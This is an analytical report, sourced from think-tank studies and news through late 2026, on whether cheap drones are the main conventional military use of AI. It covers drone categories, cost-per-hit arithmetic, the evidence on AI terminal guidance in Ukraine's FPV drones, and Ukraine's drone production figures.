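# Low-cost drones as the main conventional use of military AI, and whether states will compete to build them

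## What the claim says, and what counts as a low-cost drone

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft in military use, that a pilot steers remotely or that follows a course set before launch. Armed forces have flown drones for decades, but until recently the best-known types were large, few in number, and cost millions of dollars each, like those flown over Afghanistan and Iraq. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies began to use small drones that cost a few hundred dollars, and Russia also used long-range drones of Iranian design. In 2026 Iran and the United States used similar long-range drones against each other.

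Artificial intelligence spread through armed forces in the same years. It is used on board drones to recognise a vehicle in the camera picture and steer towards it, and in headquarters to sort intelligence and propose targets.

Based on these developments, many analysts expect AI to enter conventional war, meaning war without nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, mainly in the form of cheap drones. Cheap drones are effective in large numbers, so these analysts expect military strength to depend partly on how many a country can make, and states to compete in manufacturing. They conclude that major powers should invest heavily in production. Each step depends on the one before it but does not strictly follow from it. Drones could become AI's main use in war and still matter less than submarines or fighter aircraft. A country could also need millions of drones in a war and still be unwise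 to buy them years ahead, because the models would be out of date by the time they were needed.

### Who argues for each step

The forecast rests on the idea of "precise mass", a term from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, define it as "the high-volume use of low-cost, increasingly autonomous systems with high-accuracy guidance". For most of the last century armed forces had to choose between volume and accuracy, a choice that precise mass removes. In the Second World War fewer than one bomb in five fell within 1,000 feet of its target (Horowitz and Schwartz 2024, *Stealth and Scale*), and air forces made up for it by dropping more. Guided weapons solved the accuracy problem, but one modern American air-launched missile can cost $2 million,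 so even a rich country can afford only a limited number.

Horowitz stops short of calling drones AI's main military use. He told Lindsay, in *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, that AI could change war even more than precise mass has, and that nobody needs ChatGPT to launch a precision weapon. But one essay makes the claim in its title, *The Real AI Weapons Are Drones, Not Nukes*. According to *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), it was already clear by 2024 that drones would dominate future wars. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told Gardels, in *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, that AI and drones amount to "the largest revolution in military affairs in history". Schmidt has founded companies that make drones for Ukraine, so he knows the front better than most commentators but also has a financial interest in drones.

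Schmidt also argues from numbers, comparing Russia's target of 1,000 Shahed drones a day with the 600 Patriot interceptor missiles that Lockheed Martin produced in 2025. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a US Army War College article, gives a more theoretical version of the argument that draws on two old models of combat. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed the older one during the First World War. Suppose A units on one side each destroy enemy units at rate a, and B units on the other side do so at rate b. The sides are evenly matched when aA² = bB². A force half the size of its enemy therefore needs units four times as effective to match it.

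Lanchester had in mind soldiers and guns that keep firing. A drone that destroys itself on its target fits better with the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, in which the damage depends on the number of weapons in the salvo minus the number the defender can stop. If a defence can stop 90 drones in a night, 10 get through from a salvo of 100 and 60 from a salvo of 150, so launching 50% more drones gets six times as many through.

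Neither model deals much with whether a country can get its drones to the front and replace them, and the Hoover Institution has published an analysis arguing that low cost brings no advantage without that ability. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, doubts that "arms race" is the right description of AI competition. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI takes roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and that the real contest is over which military can adopt it. His figure covers AI in general, so it does not settle whether states will compete over drone factories.

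In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Scharre argues that the United States must make more low-cost drones and interceptors to stay ahead. Horowitz and Kahn point out that it spends less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on fielding precise mass. Horowitz and his co-authors do not want cheap drones to replace all other weapons. Horowitz and Schwartz would keep buying submarines and stealthy aircraft, which can survive because an enemy struggles to find them. The sceptics include Bronk, who argues in *America's Drone Delusion* (2025) that Ukraine's lessons do not apply to a war with China.

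### Six kinds of drone

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "drone", which covers both a $400 quadcopter and a $30 million jet. Horowitz and Kahn propose sorting drones by the weapon each one replaces or supports, and by how attritable it is, meaning how easily its owner can afford to lose and replace it.

| Kind | Job | What it replaces or supports | Typical price | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
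| FPV (first-person-view) drone | Strikes vehicles and soldiers near the front | Artillery shells, anti-tank missiles | $400–500 | Up to about 25 km |
| Reconnaissance drone | Finds targets and corrects artillery fire | Scouts and observation aircraft | $3,000–38,000 | About 50 km for cheap models |
| One-way attack drone | Strikes fixed targets far behind the front | Cruise missiles | $20,000–50,000 | Up to 2,000 km |
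| Interceptor drone | Destroys other drones in flight | Anti-aircraft missiles | $1,000–15,000 | Short |
| Large surveillance aircraft | Watches an area for many hours, often armed | Crewed surveillance aircraft, attack helicopters | Millions of dollars | Hundreds to thousands of km |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | Flies beside crewed fighters | Part of a fighter's work | $30 million (target) | Hundreds of km |

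These prices are approximate. The lower FPV figure is an estimate from Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost*, and Schmidt uses $500. ISW, the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, counts drones that work within 25 kilometres as tactical. Range depends on how the pilot's commands reach the drone. Some FPV drones now trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, gives these a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50.

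Published prices vary widely, even among drones that do the same job. Among reconnaissance drones, Ukrainska Pravda's *Fixed-wing drone for the cost of a Daewoo Lanos* (2026) puts the Babka, a simplified Ukrainian model, at about $3,000, against $38,400 for the widely used Leleka-100. But an army has to buy a working set, and several cheap aircraft with their ground equipment cost around $22,600. Among interceptors, Molloy gives $1,000 to $5,000 for Ukrainian types, while Scharre gives about $15,000 for the Merops, an American one. The price of the Shahed-136, the Iranian one-way attack drone, is the least certain. Horowitz and Kahn put it at $20,000 to $50,000, and Scharre mentions recent estimates as low as $7,000.

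The forecast about mass production concerns the first four rows. Collaborative combat aircraft are cheap only compared with a crewed fighter. A former Air Force secretary expected them to cost about a third as much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*. Some useful drones don't fit neatly into any row. The KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) lists heavy bombers as a separate category. Molloy describes one of them, the Vampire, which can carry up to 15 kilograms over 40 kilometres and return for another load. Ukrainian units use it to drop bombs, lay mines and bring food to cut-off trenches.

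### From remote control to autonomous weapons

Cheap drones do not necessarily have AI on board, and for most of the war in Ukraine they had none. The clearest way to keep low cost and AI separate is to ask who or what steers the drone, and who or what picks the target.

The pilot of a remotely controlled FPV drone does both, through goggles that show the camera picture, and the drone usually crashes if the link fails. A drone with simple automation can fly between set points, or return to base when it loses contact. Scharre puts most of today's drones in one of these two groups. No one controls a basic Shahed after launch. It uses satellite navigation to fly to coordinates that its crew entered beforehand, which takes very little that anyone would now call AI.

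Terminal guidance automates only the end of the flight. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the marked object from one camera frame to the next and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link drops. Breaking Defense (2025) described systems that took over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told Schneider that some reached 2 kilometres. Other software handles navigation. Scharre describes long-range Ukrainian drones that navigate for up to 600 miles without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures. A person still chooses the target in both cases.

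The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation without human intervention, as Horowitz explained to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Horowitz gives the example of a munition that flies to an area, checks one image after another for a Russian tank, and attacks the first match. A human chooses the area and the type of target, but not the specific tank. Such weapons aren't necessarily new or cheap. About 40 militaries have fielded some kind of autonomous weapon since the early 1980s. One example is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire at incoming missiles under the control of a fairly simple algorithm.

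This distinction is harder to apply to a real drone. Horowitz says that some Ukrainian weapons may carry a library of permitted targets to use when jamming cuts the link. Software that can only continue towards the tank the pilot marked is terminal guidance, but if it can switch to another tank from the library, the Pentagon's definition seems to cover it. An outside observer could not tell which kind of software a drone had.

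Ukraine put nearly 2 million drones under contract in 2024. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) could identify only 10,000 of them, about half of one per cent, that definitely had AI guidance, Breaking Defense reported. Her report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, adds that these systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. The share has since grown. According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI guidance spread on a large scale to FPV drones in 2025 and to medium-range drones in 2026.

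O'Brien goes much further in *AI is starting to Rule the Battlefield*, arguing that humans are leaving the loop at an accelerating pace. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) is the better guide to the present. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people with experience in Ukraine and found in August 2026 that most uncrewed systems there were far from autonomous and that all of them still required at least one human pilot. This description fits small drones better than pre-programmed long-range ones. Molloy attributes about 80 per cent of Russian battlefield casualties to tactical drones. Pilots flew most of those drones by hand, so the figure is strong evidence that cheap drones are effective, but rather weak evidence that AI is.

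### Two ways to count the cost

The price of a drone says little until one knows how often it hits. Cost per hit is the price divided by the probability of a hit. Joshi heard from Ukrainian operators that an average pilot hits perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the time, so a $500 drone at the upper figure works out as follows:

$500 ÷ 0.20 = $2,500 per hit

Better training lowers that number, and so does AI guidance if it raises the hit rate by a larger percentage than it raises the price. The measure leaves out the pilot's wages and the cost of the reconnaissance drone that found the target. It also counts a hit that only scratches a tank the same as one that destroys it.

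The other measure looks at the defender. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop a weapon, divided by what the attacker spent on it. For a Patriot missile and a Shahed, at the prices Horowitz and Kahn use:

$4,000,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 114

A ratio above one means that the defender spends more than the attacker. Shooting down the drone can still be worth the money, because it may be heading for a power station or a barracks, and the ratio doesn't include the target's value. The defender is in trouble if the attacks continue and the expensive missiles run out.

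### What else militaries do with AI

Joshi divides military AI into insight (intelligence analysis), autonomy (which includes drone guidance) and decision support (which helps commanders coordinate their forces). He told Schneider that people seeking a transformative use should look at decision support. The American evidence so far supports his view.

Most of it concerns the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources on one screen and helps staff to choose targets. Maven began as a tool for recognising objects in images. Steckler cites an official who said that this image recognition raised the number of targets American staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. American forces then struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war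 with Iran. That is about 340 a day, far below 5,000, which suggests that something other than target processing limited the rate of strikes. Steckler concludes that the speed brought no strategic success. The account of Claude's role is also dated, because Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was about to move that work elsewhere.

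Maven has kept spreading. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A month later the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Its newer uses include logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and logistics is the first example Horowitz gives when asked how AI will change armed forces.

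Large uncrewed aircraft are another candidate. On 17 June 2026 the US Air Force signed its first production contracts for collaborative combat aircraft, ordering more than 150 from Anduril and General Atomics, according to Quwa's *How Loyal Wingman UCAVs Are Evolving Into Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. In July one of them fired an air-to-air missile at a simulated target. Air Force Materiel Command stressed that humans oversaw the weapon's release. These aircraft depend on AI more than an FPV drone does, partly because they are meant to fly alongside crewed jets, but none has yet been used in a war.

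So in the American forces of late 2026, AI's main conventional use, judged by number of users, is software for staff officers. But that count is a poor measure of effect in battle, because it treats a budgeting tool and a targeting tool alike. Ukraine offers stronger evidence that drones are the main use, though even there drones and staff software support each other. Molloy reports that drones supply 86 per cent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. Schmidt, though enthusiastic about drones, says the right thing to study is the whole network that finds targets, passes on orders and strikes.

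### Why drones may come to matter more

The case for drones depends more on where costs and countermeasures are heading than on drones' present share of military AI. Guidance used to need special military electronics, but much of it now needs only the kind of parts found in consumer goods. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* covers 705 AI-related components from Russian uncrewed systems, including processors, memory and sensors, and describes them as mainly commercial-grade electronics. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, even though Russia is under Western sanctions. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a guidance module for $300, Steckler reports, so an army can afford to lose the module along with the drone.

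Horowitz names commercial manufacturing as one of the three ingredients of precise mass. The other two are AI and autonomy, and the spread of precision guidance, which is now about 50 years old. A stealth aircraft has no civilian market, so a government must pay for all of its development. Small drones grew out of a hobby and camera business that had already paid to develop the motors, batteries and flight controllers, so they are quick to copy and hard for any one country to keep to itself.

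A jammer disrupts the radio link between pilot and drone with noise, or blocks the satellite signals that the drone uses to find its position. The noise gets stronger as the drone approaches a defended target, so a remotely piloted drone is most likely to fail in its last few hundred metres. Software that needs neither the link nor the satellites can keep guiding the drone despite this jamming. Horowitz told Lindsay that heavy jamming makes more autonomy in weapons close to inevitable.

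Jamming gives armies a reason to make drones autonomous, but only up to a point. Drones that coordinate as a swarm have to exchange signals, which an enemy can also jam, so Horowitz expects some armies to prefer many autonomous drones that never communicate. Small drones can carry only small computers, and Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models for such hardware perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. A fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming, without any AI. Molloy dates the first documented Russian use of cable-guided FPV drones to March 2024, and Ukraine copied them within about a week. But the spool is heavy, the cable catches on trees, and it can't reach distant targets such as a refinery 600 miles away.

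## AI guidance on Ukraine's small attack drones

Ukraine's FPV drones were the first cheap attack drones to carry AI guidance in large numbers, so they are the best available test of how much AI improves a weapon that already works without it. The usual estimate, which comes from interviews, is that AI roughly quadruples the hit rate. The little test data from 2026 covers only the final part of the flight. But the modules are so cheap that a much smaller improvement would justify their price.

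### The last 500 metres

The end of an FPV flight is the hardest part for a human pilot. Bondar writes in her report for CSIS that the signal can lag by two to three seconds. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than 20 metres in that time, so the pilot steers towards a place the truck has already left. Russian units also protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out the pilot's signal within 200 to 300 metres. And a low-flying drone easily loses contact when a hill or a building comes between it and the pilot.

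With terminal guidance, software flies the drone for the last part of its approach to the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv of the TFL-1, a guidance module from The Fourth Law with a camera and a small computer, which takes over for about the last 500 metres. An employee drove a car along a dirt road, and the pilot flew a drone without explosives towards it. The pilot selected the car and saw a red flash on his monitor when the software locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

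Bondar, who also saw a demonstration, describes one algorithm that follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, keeps updating the target's outline as it moves. The network learned to recognise vehicles, light armour and tanks by processing hours of combat video. None of this requires a radio link, so a jammer with a range of 300 metres takes effect too late if the software locked on to the target at 500 metres.

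The network has to be small, because the computer on a drone that will soon explode has to be cheap. Ukrainian developers start from free, open-source vision models and retrain them on Ukraine's own battle footage, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*. Ukraine's drone video from 2024 alone runs to 228 years, according to Forces News. The defence ministry keeps the footage on its own computers, and companies train their models there. Only the finished software leaves, encrypted so that Russian engineers can't easily copy it from a captured drone. Developers have also found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, work better than one large model.

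Other modules divide the work between pilot and software differently. Drone manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9, one of the most widely used, can hold a drone's height and heading across a jammed area before the pilot has found a target, and can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. The ZIR module spots possible targets by itself from about a kilometre away. The head of The Fourth Law's test team stressed to NPR that, with the TFL-1, a person chooses the target.

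### Where the hit rates come from

The most quoted figures come from Bondar's report, which CSIS published in March 2025. She writes that autonomous navigation, in which she includes terminal guidance, raised the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies confirmed these rates, but Bondar did not calculate them from strike records. Soldiers know roughly how often they hit, but some of the companies sell the modules. The report does not give the number of flights, break the rates down by target, or indicate how heavy the jamming was.

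The figures of "eight or nine" and "one or two" drones per target are probably the hit rates restated, not separate evidence. A drone that hits 12 per cent of the time needs about eight attempts per hit on average (1 ÷ 0.12), and one that hits 75 per cent of the time needs 1.3. Bondar also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits only the top of her lower range, 20 per cent. Going from 20 per cent to 70 or 80 is a factor of 3.5 to 4, but going from 10 to 70 is a factor of seven.

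The hit rate without AI guidance is uncertain too. Operators told Bondar that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 per cent. But according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in the summer of 2024 that the rate for manually controlled drones in general had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent. If the official was right, AI guidance roughly doubled the hit rate. Makarchuk, an industry figure, also told Euromaidan Press that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly decreasing, so a baseline from 2024 may be too high for later years.

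The hit rate also depends on whether it is counted from launch or from lock-on. Some drones crash or lose their link before the pilot finds a target to mark, and terminal guidance can't save those. If half of all drones locked on and 75 per cent of those hit, the hit rate would be 75 per cent from lock-on but 37.5 per cent from launch. Bondar doesn't specify which count her interviewees had in mind.

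Breaking Defense used the same numbers to make a bolder estimate, that killing power would rise twelvefold if half of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance and each of those hit three or four times as often. This is a mistake, because the number of hits would rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5 if the total number of drones stayed the same and the other half hit as often as before.

### What a hit costs

An army can decide whether to buy the modules without knowing the exact hit rate, as long as it knows the lowest rate at which they are worth their price. The table below shows that rate for a $500 FPV drone. The examples are illustrative and use the lowest and highest published module prices. CSIS put the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100 in 2025, and Steckler put it at $300 in 2026.

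| Example | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module, ordinary pilot | $500 | 15% | about $3,300 |
| $50 module, Bondar's rate | $550 | 75% | about $730 |
| $50 module, lower rate | $550 | 40% | about $1,380 |
| $300 module, Bondar's rate | $800 | 75% | about $1,070 |
| $300 module, lower rate | $800 | 40% | $2,000 |
| No module, expert pilot | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |

If the true hit rate is 40 per cent, a hit costs nearly twice as much as Bondar's figures imply. With the $50 module, it would still cost only about 40 per cent of what it costs an ordinary pilot without help, and with the $300 module about 60 per cent. The $50 module pays for itself if it raises that pilot's hit rate from 15 per cent to 16.5 per cent, and the $300 module if it raises it to 24 per cent. The modules may therefore be worth buying even though the evidence is weak.

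An expert pilot gains much less. Someone who already hits 40 per cent of the time would need to reach 44 per cent with the $50 module, or 64 per cent with the $300 one, to break even. AI guidance helps most where pilots are inexperienced, and Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and less time to train them. Cost per hit does not include the training time saved. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to operate a drone with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day, whereas manual FPV flying takes many hours of practice.

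### A test with a pass mark

The closest thing to performance data from 2026 is a trial that Ukraine reported in September. The country's Ministry of Defence calls it the first large-scale test of automatic guidance under a single scenario with clear criteria, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Brave1 is the government's platform for defence technology. Seven manufacturers entered multirotor drones that could carry at least 2 kilograms. dev.ua reported that each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their drones for purchase.

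Two hits in three attempts may sound like a low bar, but the result is hard to square with a low hit rate. If a drone hits with probability p on each attempt, it passes with probability:

3p² − 2p³

A drone with a hit rate of 75 per cent has an 84 per cent chance of passing the test, so about six of seven similar entrants should pass, as they did. At a hit rate of 40 per cent, the chance of passing is 35 per cent, and six or more of the seven would pass only about once in a hundred such tests. Bondar's 70 to 80 per cent is therefore believable for a drone that has a suitable vehicle in view and 500 metres to go. The test does not measure how often crews at the front get a drone into that position, and nobody appears to have published a combat figure for 2026 that does.

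### The sceptical view from 2025

Three months after Bondar's report, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War was much less enthusiastic. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale by early June 2025.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. Stepanenko treats the software that keeps a drone locked on its target as machine learning, because developers train it for one narrow task. She reserves "AI" mostly for systems that identify and select targets themselves and adapt to what they find. By that definition, the AI revolution would not have arrived even if every drone in Ukraine had terminal guidance. Bondar's account is closer to this view than the headlines about it were, since she also calls the use of AI partial and found no full autonomy on the battlefield.

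Stepanenko's evidence on performance is harder to dismiss. Combat footage from early 2024 showed a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, lock on to an armoured vehicle and veer off at the last minute into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years still called it "raw" in May 2025. He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones with longer ranges, but that crews struggled to bring quadcopters within range of a target. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres.

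The 2026 test set almost exactly those last two tasks, a moving vehicle and a distance of 500 metres, and six manufacturers managed both, a large improvement in 16 months. The test did not measure whether a drone could get close enough in the first place, which was the manufacturer's other complaint.

Trench Art concludes that the criticisms made by Jajcay, a former drone operator disillusioned by jamming, were right at the time, but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. Dozens of Ukrainian units now fly drones with the TFL-1, according to NPR. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the company that sells it, told NPR that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective", but no published evidence supports a number anywhere near that.

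### How many drones have it

Bondar could confirm AI guidance on half of one per cent of drones in 2024, but she told Breaking Defense that the actual total might be much higher. The share has grown since then, though it is unclear by how much. She also estimated that Ukraine's military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, although Ukraine had announced no such target.

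Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has since announced a more ambitious aim in *Smart weapons*, which is to have computer vision and AI on 100 per cent of drones at the front. It gives no date or current share. It does report more than 70 AI systems in use against enemy targets, more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones, and 46 AI products on the government's online marketplace. These figures don't show how many drones use AI, because a module counts as one system whether it is on ten drones or 100,000. The ministry announced "more than 70" systems on 18 April, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine builds AI-driven defense ecosystem as over 200 companies develop drone technologies*, and ZN.ua's *Понад 70 систем із ШІ* still gave that figure on 21 August.

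Other signs suggest that AI guidance was not yet standard in early 2026. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), published in March, still lists terminal guidance modules among the technologies to prioritise. It also describes military AI as mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning a person takes part in each decision. It's quite possible that most of Ukraine's FPV drones still depend on their pilots all the way to the target.

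### What still goes wrong

Cheap onboard computers limit how far away the software can recognise a vehicle. According to Bondar, that distance has increased from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Fog, rain and snow shorten it because they obscure the view of both infrared and ordinary cameras.

Darkness is an easier problem to solve. In July 2026 The Fourth Law added a version of its drone with a thermal camera for night attacks, according to 24 Канал's *Працює вночі та під РЕБ*. On 2 December the company merged with Odd Systems, a maker of thermal cameras that Azhnyuk had also founded. Stanislavova (2026) writes in *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* that one aim was to increase production. A thermal camera makes each drone more expensive, so the cost per hit at night is probably higher than the table shows.

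Both armies put out decoys such as inflatable tanks and false artillery. Bondar lists them among the most pressing problems for target recognition, yet she also writes that AI can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Her report has no test results showing which effect is larger. Decoys should be less of a problem for terminal guidance than for automatic search, because a pilot has already judged the target to be real, but if the pilot is wrong, the software will still guide the drone to the decoy.

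Real targets also change as crews add nets and new camouflage, and what appears on a drone's camera varies along the front. Bondar told Breaking Defense that both sides had dug in around Bakhmut, while elsewhere small squads of Russian soldiers were crossing open ground. Developers therefore have to keep retraining their models on recent video. Armies at peace have none of their own, but they may be able to get it from Ukraine. Enabled Intelligence, an American start-up, has added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to its library for training military AI, according to *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026).

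Even a drone that hits its target may not destroy it. Ukrainian operators expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable" radius, so it will probably hit the tank but not necessarily where the armour is thin. The VGI-9 lets the pilot make small corrections during the final approach, but only if the radio link still works. An expert pilot with a clear picture can aim for the thin armour, so the software's advantage may be smaller in vehicles destroyed than in hits.

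### The cable as a rival

Both armies turned to fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming while machine vision was unreliable. Stepanenko writes that Russian developers worked on cable-guided drones alongside machine vision, probably so that they wouldn't have to wait for the software to mature. By June 2025 Ukraine was racing to catch up with Russia's production. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a public event, Bondar called the cable "a much simpler solution" than AI and said that it carries a better picture than any wireless link. But the weight of the spool reduces how much explosive the drone can carry.

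A cable keeps the pilot connected to the drone even where a hill would block a radio signal, but the pilot still has to fly the drone into the target by hand, so the hit rate depends on skill. Terminal guidance software takes over the most difficult flying, but the pilot normally needs a working radio link to find and mark the target. Where Russian jammers cover the whole approach, a cable is more useful than software that only takes over for the last 500 metres. The software is probably better for a new pilot chasing a truck.

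StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) estimated in April that 32 per cent of Ukraine's drones and 24 per cent of Russia's were using fibre-optic control. It doesn't explain where these numbers come from, so they are only a rough guide. If they are roughly right, Ukraine had overtaken Russia in fibre-optic use within a year, and about a third of Ukraine's drones were already protected from jamming without relying on AI.

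Cable-guided drones have also given defenders a new use for AI. Jamming doesn't work against these drones, so soldiers have to shoot them down. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* describes a gun turret that finds the drone, tracks it and calculates its path before the operator presses a button to confirm. A Ukrainian drone brigade had used the turret in combat by May 2026.

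### Drones that search, and drones in groups

Some units now routinely use software that steers a drone to a chosen target, but software that chooses the target is much rarer. In early 2025, for example, the company The Fourth Law described five steps to full autonomy. The first, terminal guidance, was already in serial production. Automatic bomb release was in the laboratory, and automatic targeting was still in testing. The last two steps were navigation without GPS and automatic take-off and landing. The company hopes that once the steps work together, a pilot will only have to launch the drone and mark a point on the map.

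Some drones at the front may already select targets without a pilot. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that they were using the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Its software can pick out a particular target from a stored set, lock on and guide the drone in, with or without a pilot. It is unclear from the soldiers' account how often they let it operate without one. LB.ua also reports that investigators found signs of independent target choice in the wreckage of a Russian drone.

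The strongest Ukrainian claim comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a drone developer, who told *New Scientist* in 2026 about an experiment near Bakhmut roughly two years earlier. He said his side sent drones into an assigned area, where they lost contact with their operators, searched for targets and attacked by themselves. Сизов, who relays the interview, adds that the technology has not come into wide use. Nobody watched the attacks, because there was no link to the drones, so the developers judged the result by the destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers they found in the area afterwards. The account is fair evidence that Ukraine tried autonomous search in combat, but poor evidence of how well the drones told one target from another.

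Ukraine has made less progress with coordinated groups of drones, although several operations superficially resemble swarms. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all of the machines remotely. In May 2025 a Ukrainian start-up reported the first autonomous missions of a "mothership", a larger drone that can release two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres away. The mothership extends the range of small drones, but two drones on one carrier don't need to coordinate much.

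Drones in a true swarm share information and divide targets among themselves. Bondar found only small-scale Ukrainian experiments with swarms in early 2025. Russia may have been slightly ahead. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert cited by Stepanenko described Russian groups of two to six drones, with wings in different colours so they could recognise one another. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, still as a test.

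## Ukraine's drone industry and its European partners

Ukraine made between 3,000 and 5,000 FPV drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*. Production grew at least six-hundredfold in three years, while Russia was bombing the factories. Few of the early drones carried any AI, so the industry provides little evidence about AI's part in the forecast. It provides much better evidence about whether large numbers of drones decide battles and whether other states respond by cooperating or competing.

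### What the production figures count

Officials and journalists often quote output, capacity and orders interchangeably, though the figures for output are the lowest. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024, according to *Game of drones*, a commentary from OSW, a research institute in Warsaw. The defence ministry said in April 2026 that the country had made more than 4 million in 2025 and planned to make more than 7 million in 2026 (Wall, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*, 2026).

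Higher figures come from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from President Zelensky's remarks as reported in Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026), and from Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026), a newsletter on the country's weapons. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the figures count different things.

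| Figure | What it measures | Which drones | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | Output in 2024 | All types | OSW |
| About 3 million | Output in 2025 | FPV only | Just Security |
| Over 4 million | Output in 2025 | All types | Defence ministry, April 2026 |
| Over 7 million | Target for 2026 | All types | Defence ministry, April 2026 |
| Over 8 million a year | Capacity | FPV only | Security council, January 2026 |
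| 10 million a year | Capacity, or current rate of output | All types | Zelensky, July 2026 |
| 9 million | Planned purchases in 2026 | All types | Kryzhanivska, November 2026 |

Ukraine made about 3 million FPV drones in 2025. At the start of 2026, its factories could make more than 8 million a year with enough funding, so they had probably been using well under half of their capacity.

Zelensky's figure is the hardest to interpret. "We make 10 million drones a year," he said. "Ten, and it will be 20." TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) treats the 10 million as both capacity and output. According to Scroll.media's *Ukraine Can Produce 10 Million Drones Per Year*, a deputy defence minister had already claimed the capacity to make 10 million a year, so Zelensky may have been repeating that capacity figure. If he meant the pace factories had reached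 by July, output for the whole of 2026 will be lower.

The 9 million figure is for drones the state plans to buy, some of which may arrive in 2027. It is higher than April's production target, probably because the European Union only began paying for drones under a large new loan at the end of June.

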